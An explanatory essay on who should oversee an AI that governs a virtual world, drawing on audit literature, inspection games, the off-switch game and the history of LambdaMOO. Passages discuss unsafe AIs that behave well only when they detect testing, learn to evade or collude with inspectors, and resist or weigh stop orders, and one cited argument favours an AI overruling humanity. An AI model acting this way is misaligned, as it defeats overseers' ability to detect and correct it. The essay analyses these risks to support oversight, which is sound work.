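# Who Should Oversee an AI System in a Position of Trust

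## An AI that runs a virtual world, and what outside oversight means

External oversight of an AI system means that a party controlled by neither the system nor its operator checks the system, with access to evidence and some power to get problems corrected. The operator is the company or body that deploys the system and can change or withdraw it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems face less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. An AI that governs a place where people spend part of their lives probably needs closer oversight than one that suggests films, which can go largely unwatched.

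Suppose a single AI system manages a persistent online world, which keeps running when individual users leave. Its 100,000 residents build houses, run shops, talk in private and save money in a local currency. The AI can alter objects, read private messages, expel people, issue currency and write the activity log. Residents would notice some uses of these powers but never learn of others. Human administrators of real online worlds have held much the same powers for decades.

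| Power of the managing AI | What a resident sees | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Alter objects | The object as it stands now | A copy of its earlier state |
| Read private messages | Nothing | A record of every message the AI opened |
| Expel people | A neighbour's absence, perhaps a reason | The evidence behind the reason, and similar cases that ended differently |
| Issue currency | Prices and their own balance | The total supply, and who received the new money |
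| Write the activity log | Whatever entries the AI shows | A second record that the AI cannot edit |

The managing AI's control of the log makes its other four powers harder to check, because anyone who investigates an expulsion by reading the log is reading the AI's own account.

A dialogue between a human and an AI, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes a similar case. One speaker proposes a game world run by a hierarchy of AI layers, with an "Overseer" at the top and lower layers that handle the world's laws, characters and scenery. Only the Overseer knows that humans exist, and it treats them as something like technical support. The other speaker objects that a system which doesn't know its decisions are real cannot reason about what is at stake, which is harmless in a game but dangerous if someone applies the design to anything else.

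The proposer and the objector then argue about whether the Overseer would stop when told to. If its goal is for humans and AI to survive and thrive together, it would treat an order to stop as one more thing to weigh. If it calculated that stopping would hurt that joint outcome, its goal would give it a reason to continue. The objector wants the Overseer to accept correction regardless of that calculation. The proposer ends by wondering whether the arrangement needs another check from outside, and leaves open what that check would be.

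### What makes a role a position of trust

Today the managing AI would most likely be a language-model agent, which is a text-generating model that acts through tools and can plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats such agents as a new instance of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The problem arises when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent), whose goals may differ and who usually knows more about what is going on. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, who warns that delegation exposes the principal to abuse when the agent has "discretion the exercise of which cannot easily be observed or verified".

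A position of trust is a role whose holder has power over other people's interests, has discretion in using it, and acts in ways those people cannot easily check. All three conditions must be met. A program that shuffles cards for an online poker table affects people's money, but it has no discretion because it follows one fixed rule. A chess server that rules on disputed draws can deprive a player of a title, but both players can replay the moves and check the ruling.

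The managing AI has discretion because nobody can write instructions complete enough to remove it. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without specifying the platform, customers or methods. An instruction to keep a virtual world pleasant and solvent leaves much more open. Kolt also draws on the fiduciary law scholar Tamar Frankel to argue that power delegated for a narrow purpose can generally be used much more widely. For example, an AI allowed to open residents' messages to look for threats could also open them to find out what residents would pay for a larger house.

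Kolt notes that the information gap exists both before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, an operator may be unable to tell whether a general-purpose agent can do a specialised job. Afterwards, it may be unable to tell whether the agent did the job well, or ethically. Closer supervision narrows the gap but reduces the benefit of delegating, because a human who approves every decision of the managing AI is more or less running the world personally.

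The law treats people in similar roles, such as doctors, trustees and company directors, as fiduciaries, who must act in the interest of those who depend on them. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out that this duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI, and argues that it should. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the idea to the developer of an AI assistant, not the assistant itself. He identifies three features of the relationship: the developer's discretionary control, the user's vulnerability, and a reliance that grows with time. Users cannot inspect the training data or the monitoring systems, and leaving doesn't protect them from choices the developer has already made. Leaving would be even harder for a resident with a house, a shop and five years of friendships inside the virtual world.

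Lange says that discretion over someone's welfare does not by itself create a fiduciary relationship, since employers have it over employees. On his account, the relationship also requires an undertaking, open or implied, to act in the other person's interest. A position of trust is a wider category that requires no undertaking, so the AI would be in one even if its operator had promised the residents nothing.

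A second difference limits how far this literature applies. Most of it concerns an assistant that serves one user, whereas the managing AI has 100,000 users who want incompatible things. Expelling a harasser, for example, helps his neighbours but harms him. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) calls an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts the user's interests first. The paper suggests that an AI could be more loyal than a human professional, since the AI presumably has no salary or pride to protect, though others dispute that presumption. Aguirre and colleagues concede that the word "loyalty" fits less well when a system serves a group, and Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. For powers like expelling residents and issuing money, a magistrate or a central banker seems a better comparison than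 a family doctor. Residents can expect the AI to apply the same rules to everyone and to give reasons, though it cannot take everyone's side.

### Aims, competence and instructions

If the managing AI expels 400 residents overnight, nearly all of them critics of a recent price rise, and the logged reason is "coordinated fraud", at least three explanations would fit the facts.

The AI's aims may be at fault. Training may have taught it to keep complaints low, and removing people who complain does that. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that when designers leave something they care about out of an objective, the system will often push it to an extreme to do better on the rest. Or the AI may have had good aims but judged badly, mistaking a hundred similarly worded protests for the work of a fraud ring. The third possibility is that the operator told it to remove these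 people. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that models generally prioritize system instructions, which come from the company deploying the agent, over the user's. Residents would have no reason to know about such an instruction.

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) make a closely related distinction between competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do what people expect of it, and alignment trust, the belief that it has the right commitments towards them. They add that people may place alignment trust in the assistant or in its developer, and may be wrong about either. In one of their examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend choosing holidays to suit her, but the assistant favours airlines and hotels that paid for this treatment, as its designers intended.

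The line between aims and competence is less clear. Gabriel and colleagues classify a medical assistant as misaligned if it gives dangerous advice because its developers trained it on an amateur forum, but it could equally be called incompetent. Brundage and colleagues put wrong goals and unreliable performance in one category of risk and deliberate misuse by people in another. If a resident tricked the managing AI into expelling a rival, the AI might have good aims but poor judgement.

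The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Better training doesn't change what the operator orders, and a new instruction may not correct an AI that misreads evidence. The distinction also affects what counts as misconduct, which here means using authority outside its permitted scope or against the people it should serve, whatever the cause. An AI that expels critics on the operator's orders commits misconduct even though it obeyed. If it has the authority to decide a hard fraud case, reads the evidence fairly and still gets the case wrong, it has made an honest error. Erickson also separates misconduct from honest error for fiduciaries, who must act in good faith and will sometimes be wrong.

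### Five questions about any overseer

An overseer is any person, body or program that does the checking. It may be a monitor, which reviews an AI system's actions or written reasoning while the system is running. It may also carry out an audit, which is a structured examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard or claim. Whether the oversight is external, and whether it is any good, depends on who checks, what they can see, what standard they use, what they can make happen, and who appoints and pays them, not on whether it is called monitoring or auditing.

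An auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an audit separately on the auditor's impartiality, whether the auditor and the audited system share a substrate, and the evidence. An operator might have a second copy of the managing AI review the first. The copy took no part in the expulsions, but it has the same substrate and would probably share whatever blind spot produced them. Existing law mostly addresses impartiality. The EU AI Act provides for assessment either through the company's own internal control or by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated for the work. It leaves substrate and evidence open, as does New York City's rule on bias audits of automated hiring tools.

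Outside inspectors also need enough access to do their work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that many rigorous audits need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that more data or computing power may make an important audit possible even if the company refuses access to the model. For example, a year of expulsion records would let an inspector compare how the managing AI treated critics and other residents for the same behaviour, without access to the model. Lange would also show reviewers the training data, the monitoring systems and the developer's own cost estimates. Without these, nobody can dispute a company's claim that monitoring for some harm is too expensive.

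An inspector who finds that the AI read 9,000 private messages last month can judge whether that was a breach only if there is a rule to apply, and the operator may never have written one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its practice against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The evaluation matters because a company that claims very little will easily pass the verification. Gabriel and colleagues ask for claims precise enough for someone to prove them false. "We keep residents safe" is too vague for that, but an inspector can check a claim such as "The AI opens a private message only after a resident reports it."

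A finding can lead to anything from a private memo to an order suspending the AI's power to expel users. Lange's outside reviewers have the authority to publish, which puts pressure on an operator. But publication works slowly, and a shopkeeper who has lost her shop needs someone who can reopen her account. Gabriel and colleagues therefore also give outside bodies the job of providing users with redress. Speed matters for audits too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They recommend deep periodic reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous automated monitoring.

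Finally, how an inspector is appointed and paid can undermine all the arrangements described above. An operator that chooses its inspector, pays the fee and may decline to renew the contract can influence what the inspector sees and reports. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent study of ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

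### Self-restraint and the operator's own controls

Gabriel and colleagues argue that grounds for trusting an AI assistant can come from its design, the practices of the organisation behind it and governance by third parties. In the virtual world, these correspond to the managing AI's self-restraint, the operator's controls and external oversight.

Self-restraint has the advantage of covering every decision as the AI makes it, which no inspector can do. But it leaves the AI to judge its own misconduct, and it offers little protection against errors the AI doesn't notice or improper instructions it is disposed to follow. Residents also can't tell from the outside whether the AI is restraining itself, since a scrupulous AI and a deceptive one could write the same log.

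The operator is better placed than anyone to act. It can withdraw the AI, restore yesterday's backup or rewrite the instructions, and it can set up internal review boards and testing teams separate from the people who build the system. Gabriel and colleagues recommend all of these measures for developers but doubt they are enough, because commercial goals compete with users' interests and a company that breaks its own commitments suffers few consequences. Lange explains that, in law, a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgement under such a conflict. An operator reviewing the expulsion of people who complained about its own prices has much the same conflict.

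Outsiders know less, arrive later, and usually need the operator's cooperation to see anything. They may also have to read private messages themselves to find out whether the AI has been reading them improperly. Lange makes a similar point about monitoring by developers, whose capacity to detect harm to users also gives them power over those users. External oversight is therefore a poor substitute for the other two levels. If 400 residents have lost their accounts, the operator can restore them within the hour, but someone else should investigate whether the operator ordered the expulsions.

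## Arguments for and against assuming good intentions

An operator might answer that nobody has shown a need for such an investigation. Its AI passed every test before release, has run the world for two years, and is popular with most residents. Inspections cost money, slow down decisions, and expose private messages to more people. The idea that a good ruler needs no watching is also very old. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) recalls that in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

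The strength of this answer depends on what two years of good behaviour prove, what inspection would change, how often inspectors are wrong, and what residents may demand even of a well-meaning AI.

### What a clean record proves

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good aims when the AI might know that someone is watching. Bayes' rule determines exactly how much evidence should change a belief, by comparing how likely the evidence is if the belief is true with how likely it is if the belief is false.

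Suppose there is a 5% chance that the managing AI is unsafe, meaning that it would misuse its powers given the opportunity. A safe AI passes every test. An unsafe one passes each test 90% of the time, independently of the others, so it would pass ten in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that an AI with ten clean tests is unsafe is then

(0.05 × 0.35) ÷ (0.05 × 0.35 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.018.

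Ten clean tests lower the risk from 5% to about 1.8%, and 38 would bring it under 0.1%, which supports the operator. But if an unsafe AI can tell when it is being tested and always behaves well then, safe and unsafe AIs would both pass every time, and a pass would give the operator no information about which one they have.

| How an unsafe AI performs in tests | Risk after 10 clean tests | Risk after 100 clean tests |
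|---|---|---|
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 1.8% | Under 0.001% |
| Half of unsafe AIs always pass, half pass 90% of the time | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Always passes | 5% | 5% |

An AI with the wrong goal can pass every test without trying to deceive anyone. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo describe how a system may learn a substitute goal that matches reward for most of its training but diverges from it later, perhaps only after release. For example, a managing AI that had learned to keep complaints low would pass a test in which it couldn't expel residents who complained, because it would have to treat them well to keep complaints low.

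Ten tests also provide less evidence than ten independent ones if the same team wrote them all and overlooked the same thing each time. If they amount to a single test repeated, the risk falls only from 5% to 4.5%.

Better evidence comes from checks that the AI can't tell apart from ordinary work. If an unsafe AI would pass such a check only half the time, passing five would lower the risk to about 0.16%. An inspector could run these checks by reviewing a random sample of last year's expulsions, chosen after the AI had decided them.

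A clean record is still some evidence of good intentions, and the 5% is only an assumption. An operator that started at 0.1% would have less reason to pay for inspections, but it would need evidence for that figure, such as results from experiments that give AI systems real opportunities for misconduct. Tallinn and Ngo conclude that people who delegate to AI systems will have to monitor and evaluate them continuously to keep them trustworthy.

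An AI might behave well only because it expects an inspector to review its decisions. The inspector would then learn little about its aims, but residents would still benefit from its good behaviour.

### How inspection affects misconduct

Game theorists study this effect with the inspection game, in which one player can break a rule and the other can check. Suppose the managing AI can open private messages to learn what residents would pay for a larger house. If it opens them, it gains *g* when nobody checks and loses *L* when the inspector checks. Each inspection costs the inspector *c*, and catching an abuse prevents damage of *d*.

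Neither player has one best choice. If the inspector always checked, the AI would behave, and the checks would waste money. If the inspector then stopped, the AI would have every reason to start again. In the only equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing its own behaviour alone, both act at random with particular probabilities. When the inspector checks with probability *q*, the AI expects (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* from abuse. That equals the zero it gets from behaving when

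*q* = *g*/(*g* + *L*).

When the AI abuses its power with probability *p*, an inspection is worth *pd* − *c* to the inspector. That is zero when

*p* = *c*/*d*.

With *g* = 1, *L* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 20, the inspector checks 20% of the time and the AI abuses its power 5% of the time. Raising the penalty *L* from 4 to 9 cuts inspections to 10% but leaves abuse at 5%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each player's rate depends only on the other player's payoffs. When the penalty is harsher, the inspector checks less often, until abuse is as tempting as before.

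Reducing abuse in this model requires cheaper inspections or an inspector who cares more about the damage, which is a reason to consider inspectors other than the operator. If residents bear three quarters of the damage, an operator that counts only its own losses sets *d* at 5 instead of 20, and the equilibrium rate of abuse rises to 20%. An outside inspector who answered to the residents would count all the damage.

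Inspectors also make mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes versions of the game in which an inspection may raise a false alarm or miss a violation. If the inspector in the example misses half of all abuses, it has to check 40% of the time to have the same effect, and abuse doubles to 10%. If it misses 85%, the AI gains from abuse even when the inspector checks every time.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a situation in which an inspector can make only a limited number of visits over a longer period, and the other player can count them. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule, the other player obeys the rules as long as visits remain. An inspector of the virtual world could therefore publish how often it checks, provided that it keeps the dates secret and never lets the AI see that the year's visits have run out.

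All of this assumes that the AI has something to lose, and it is not obvious what. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer for models in training. It studies two models, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to send an answer for closer review. The penalty for a bad answer is an update to the solver's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. An incentive here means only that the training signal makes some behaviour more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

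Their equilibrium has the same structure as the one above, except that the auditor's payoff also falls when it reviews an answer that turns out to be fine. If inspecting an innocent AI lowers the inspector's payoff by a further 2 in the example, perhaps because the operator complains, abuse rises from 5% to about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues also show that no fixed set of rewards will keep the solver behaving well while the auditor does no checking, so they keep adjusting the rewards as both models learn. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, one agent wrote code and another checked it, and the method reduced hallucinations on programming benchmarks by up to 52%. Faulty code from a small model is very different from the abuse of power, but the penalty would work in the same way, by changing the AI through retraining, whether or not the AI fears it.

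Inspection of an AI probably works more by correction than by deterrence. Deterrence works only if the AI foresees the penalty and changes its plans to avoid it, and threats can't prevent mistakes it doesn't recognise. An inspector can still find those mistakes and have the operator retrain the AI, remove a permission or restore the accounts. If the AI opens messages improperly every week and the chance of inspection is one in five each week, the inspector will on average catch it in the fifth week. The operator can also apply one correction to every copy of the model, whereas punishing a dishonest clerk doesn't change the others.

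The formula for abuse no longer applies to such an AI, because the AI doesn't adjust its behaviour to the inspector's. Its training determines how often it misbehaves. Inspection is worthwhile if that rate, multiplied by the damage averted, exceeds the cost of inspecting. The damage averted includes all the damage the AI would have done in later weeks.

Deterrence still has some role. The company operating an AI may watch it more closely to avoid a fine. An AI that plans ahead might behave well to avoid retraining, but it would also have a reason to hide what it had done. Correction can lead to concealment too, since an AI retrained only on the abuses an inspector catches may learn to avoid the inspector. Agarwal and colleagues train the auditor along with the solver because a solver can learn to exploit the weaknesses of an auditor that never changes.

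### Deferring to people who make mistakes

People can correct an AI only if it lets them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. Its goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. If the human always stops harmful acts and permits useful ones, the robot never loses by waiting, because she would press the switch only to prevent a mistake. A robot that is already certain what is good for her learns nothing from her decision, and it loses something whenever she presses the switch wrongly.

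Suppose the managing AI plans to demolish a derelict district and build a market. The plan has a 0.9 chance of being worth +10 to residents and a 0.1 chance of being worth −20, because people may still be using the buildings. Acting alone yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A perfect overseer would block the plan only when it was bad, which yields 9. An overseer who makes the wrong decision at rate *e* yields

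0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

Deferring is better than acting alone only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Nine of the eleven points in the last term come from blocking good plans and two from approving bad ones. An overseer who approved everything would do no harm beyond the burden of asking, so oversight makes things worse mainly by blocking good plans.

| Chance that the plan is bad | Value if bad | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring is best if *e* is below |
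|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 1% | −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 1% | −1,000 | −0.1 | 9.9 − 19.9*e* | 50% |

The most serious objection to oversight is that the more reliable the AI becomes, the more accurate its overseers have to be to improve on it. When only 1% of its plans are bad, an overseer who is wrong 5% of the time does more harm than good. Only experiments can show whether real overseers do better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be acting irresponsibly if it showed the child a big red off switch.

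Rare disasters change the result. If the harm from a bad plan is 1,000 instead of 20, an AI acting alone would do better to drop the plan, but asking an overseer is still worthwhile even if the overseer is wrong nearly half the time. The managing AI could therefore move benches without permission but wait for approval before it deletes a district.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general rule for a robot whose belief about the value of its plan follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its incentive to wait is

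*Δ* = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ measures how much more likely the human is to permit a plan as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait if it is unsure and the human can tell good plans from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random.

Two later papers reach compatible results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

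Designers can't solve the problem by making an AI as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful. They also show that the loss grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from, and the managing AI can choose from thousands.

### Correction as a constraint

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it calculates from its own estimates that waiting is better. Suppose the managing AI correctly believes that its overseers err 10% of the time, but believes that 1% of its plans are bad when the true figure is 10%. It calculates 9.7 for acting alone and about 8.9 for deferring, so it acts. With the true figure, acting alone yields 7 and deferring yields 7.9. The AI chose wrongly because it was overconfident, one of the faults oversight is meant to find.

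An alternative is to make accepting correction a constraint. The AI would then obey an order to stop without weighing it against its other goals, much as a chess player doesn't consider whether an illegal move would help. Tallinn and Ngo propose something close to this, which they call the "principle of deference". They advise against designing an AI that acts when the people it serves have explicitly told it not to, even if it believes it understands their interests better than they do.

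The principle applies only to orders not to act. Tallinn and Ngo think an AI should sometimes refuse an instruction to do something, particularly something illegal or unethical. The managing AI could therefore refuse its operator's order to expel critics, but it would have to comply with an order to stop expelling people. This limits the harm a bad operator could do with the principle, but the operator could still order the AI to stop sending records to an outside inspector. Someone has to specify whose orders the AI must obey, and on which subjects.

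One disadvantage of a constraint is that the AI will obey mistaken orders. In the market example, overseers who err 30% of the time would reduce the value of the plan from 7 to 5.7. The usual reply is that people can recover more easily from not building a market than from an AI that decides for itself when to ignore them. That seems right for demolition but less so for emergencies. If the AI is stopping a theft of residents' savings, an order to halt may be the most harmful order an overseer can give.

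It is also unclear how to build such a constraint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Nate Soares and others could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Training an AI to obey stop orders has the same problem as relying on a clean record, since the AI may have learned to obey only in situations like those in training.

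### Whether a benevolent ruler needs a check

Some political philosophers hold that even if the operator could prove that its AI has good intentions and good judgment, residents would still have grounds for complaint.

*The Federalist No. 51* (1788, Founders Online edition), probably by James Madison, is an essay supporting the proposed United States Constitution. It discusses how to keep the branches of government within their limits in practice. Madison thought written limits were inadequate and wanted to arrange the government so that its parts would be the means of "keeping each other in their proper places". By that standard, an operator's published policy on private messages isn't enough, and some other body needs its own powers to hold the AI to that policy.

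The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason this matters even if the AI never breaks the policy. He belongs to the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), which defines freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes his definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. Having this power counts as domination even if no one uses it. Hamilton's examples include a slave whose kind master never interferes, and a spouse who praises a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst.

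A shopkeeper in the virtual world could be in much the same position. The AI has always treated her fairly, but it could close her shop tonight without answering to anyone. She might therefore keep quiet about a price rise, and the activity log would contain no record of interference. She lacks what Pettit called "antipower", a means of holding the more powerful party to account. This could be an appeal to someone who can reopen her shop.

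Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares this idea with the philosopher Niko Kolodny's account of subordination, which concerns having another individual as one's master. Kolodny does not tie subordination closely to freedom. A resident could make either complaint without having suffered any loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people generally accept that domination comes in degrees. A visitor who can log off therefore has much less to complain of than someone whose income and friendships are in the virtual world.

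One objection is that software can't dominate anyone because it has no will. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, since algorithms have no intentions, leave officials less discretion and aren't affected by hunger or mood. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions, or the algorithm may just carry out the will of its creators. Their argument also applies better to a fixed rule than to the managing AI, which has a great deal of discretion. And if the AI has no will of its own, the shopkeeper depends on the will of the operator instead.

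In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate people but denies that this is always bad. He points out that the argument against such domination would also apply to God, whom nobody could control or remove. Anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject some step in that argument, and Luck rejects the claim that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every advanced alien civilisation. An AI that can overrule humanity stops the attack, and Luck judges this future better than one in which the AI had to obey. He adds that parents rightly have power over their children that the children don't control.

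Luck's conclusion is about a ruler that interferes only for the right reasons, and he says he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be one. That doubt matters more for the managing AI than for God, who is good by definition. The operator would have to infer the AI's goodness from its record, which is weak evidence. Residents also give up little by insisting on an appeal, whereas humanity in Luck's scenario would have to give up its only protection against a terrible mistake.

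The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold consider life under an AI that is better than the people it governs. They argue that safe AI has to be ethically superhuman, because humans do badly by the standards they want machines to meet. But machines that hold to those standards may also enforce them. People might lose the freedom to favour their own group, for example, and the machines might restrict them so skilfully that nobody would notice. Price and Vold call this life in a "well-curated moral zoo". They also give a nearer-term example, an AI that allocates health care more fairly than people do and takes some discretion away from senior doctors.

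Their argument supports a check on the AI, since residents can't object to fences they can't see. But it also counts against one, because the overseers would have the failings that made a better-behaved AI attractive. For example, if the managing AI gives newcomers fair access to land and a council of older residents can overrule it, the council may use that power to keep newcomers out.

Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) turns this into a general objection to Pettit. It argues that people strong enough to resist their government are also strong enough to dominate any individual among them, so escaping domination by the ruler means accepting domination by everyone else. Lovett and Pettit's reply, *Preserving Republican Freedom*, restates the objection as a conflict between two requirements: the law must robustly protect each individual, and the people acting together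 must control the state that makes the law.

For the virtual world, the objection is a good reason to limit what overseers can do. A council that can suspend an expulsion but never order one has much less power over an unpopular resident than one that can do both. An inspector who sees only the messages the AI opened learns less about residents than one who can read everything. These limits reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a council can still do harm by refusing to suspend an unjust expulsion.

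### Who guards the guardians

If overseers can abuse their position, they seem to need overseers too. Hurwicz traces this problem to the Roman satirist Juvenal, who wrote about a husband setting guards over his wife and asked who would guard the guards. Those guards would need guards too, and so on without end, but Hurwicz remarks that nobody has an infinite supply of guardians.

Hurwicz thought the problem less hopeless than it looks. Some enforcement needs no guardian. Spikes in a car park, for example, slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest and have enough power or standing to discourage misconduct by others, and well-functioning societies try to choose judges from among them. Self-interest can also lead people to stop misconduct. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors,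 who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which also helped their careers.

He also argued that the chain of guardians can form a circle. In his example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Elections can create a similar circle. Police watch the citizens, elected officials supervise the police, and the citizens can vote the officials out. In the virtual world, the AI would enforce the rules on residents, an elected council would supervise the AI, and residents would replace a council that did the job badly.

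Hurwicz's circle works only if being watched leads to honest behaviour, and his example of elections assumes a free vote. The managing AI could undermine both. It carries the residents' messages, writes the log that the council reads, and would presumably count the ballots. Hurwicz distinguishes the game that the rule-makers intended from the "true game", which includes every illegal move a player can make. Here, one of the AI's illegal moves would be to hide a scandal until after the election. The residents would need a system that the AI doesn't run for voting and for at least some of their news.

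Collusion can also defeat a circle of monitors, as it defeated the chain of supervisors in the bribery case. Agarwal and colleagues warn that an AI and its auditor may collude. Even without collusion, three monitors built from the same model might each approve the same bad expulsion and then approve one another's reviews of it.

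## How people who ran virtual worlds were held to account

Online worlds run by people have tried both user votes and elected councils. Users of LambdaMOO, a text-based world that opened in 1990, could vote on orders to its administrators. After an employee of the Icelandic company CCP cheated in its space game, EVE Online, the company promised players elected auditors. In both worlds, users ended up with little say in how the administrators used their powers.

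### LambdaMOO and its wizards

Xerox researcher Pavel Curtis ran LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world, on a company computer in Palo Alto. He modelled its setting on his own house. A user who entered the living room read a description of the room and the people in it, then typed commands to talk or act. Users could also program new objects and build new rooms.

On LambdaMOO, a small group of programmers called wizards maintained the database. Only they could "toad" a user, which there meant erasing both the character and the account. According to Stanford University's *The History of LambdaMoo*, a student project, the wizards at first had complete control over who came in and what users could do there. Users disliked that so few people held so much power, and the wizards had more disputes to settle than they could manage.

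In December 1992 Curtis announced that the wizards would from then on be technicians who maintained the system and left social matters to the users. He acknowledged that he could still shut down the virtual world at any moment, and users had only his word that they had "nothing to fear on that score for the foreseeable future".

The policy ran into trouble within four months. In March 1993 a user called Mr. Bungle entered the crowded living room with a "voodoo doll", a program that attributed actions to other people's characters without their consent. He used it to write scenes of sexual violence involving two women's characters. When people threw him out, he continued from another room until a long-standing user stopped him with a program that locked his character in a cage.

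The journalist Julian Dibbell told the story in *A Rape in Cyberspace*, published in *The Village Voice* in 1993. One of the victims asked for Bungle to be toaded, or deleted, and as many as 50 users agreed over the next day. But only a wizard (an administrator) could do it, and the wizards had promised not to make such decisions. Some users objected that no rule forbade what Bungle had done. Others wanted the wizards back in charge. Others thought people should simply block an abuser's text, although that would have hidden it only from the victims and not from everyone else in the room. About 30 people met for almost three hours and settled nothing. Afterwards a wizard called JoeFeedback, who had been at the meeting, deleted Bungle on his own authority.

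JoeFeedback had no neutral option. He was supposed to wait for an instruction from the community, which had no procedure for giving one. If he had done nothing, the victims would have had to go on sharing the living room with Bungle. (They had to anyway, in a sense, because the same person soon got a new internet account and came back as Dr. Jest.)

Curtis, who had been away on business, responded by building a voting system into the database and declaring that its results would bind the wizards. He didn't put that decision to a vote. Stanford University's *The Government of LambdaMoo* describes the steps:

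1. A user drafted a petition for some change that needed a wizard's technical powers to reach a social goal, and collected ten signatures.
2. A wizard vetted it. The petition had to concern a suitable subject, be precise enough to carry out, be technically feasible, and be unlikely to damage the system or conflict with real-world law.
3. The petition then needed signatures equal to 5% of the average number of votes in all ballots.
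4. Users voted for two weeks, and the proposal passed if at least twice as many people voted for it as against it.

If ballots drew 600 votes on average, for example, a petition needed 30 signatures, and a vote of that size needed 400 in favour.

Users voted on about a dozen measures in the first eight months. The results included a command for ejecting disruptive guests and a system of arbitration. Any user with four months' experience could volunteer as an arbitrator. The parties to a dispute chose one together, or got one at random if they couldn't agree. The arbitrator heard both sides and posted a decision on a mailing list for the case. Penalties ranged from a smaller building quota to toading.

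The system began to break down in 1994. A user called SamIAm, who had been among the first to call for Bungle's deletion, lost his access without the normal arbitration because of what Stanford University calls the "delicacy of charges". In 1995, ballots for a bill of rights and a constitution failed, partly because few users were interested and partly because it was unclear how far the proposals would restrict expression. The wizards took back social decisions on 16 May 1996, about three and a half years after giving them up. They explained that the line between technical and social matters was less clear than they had believed.

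The voting rules support the wizards' explanation, even though it also justified their return to power. When a wizard rejected a petition on the grounds that it would probably damage the system, that technical judgement settled a social question, and few users could have checked it. The voodoo doll raised the same difficulty. It was a piece of code, so removing it was a technical job, but whether users may attribute words and actions to other people is a social question.

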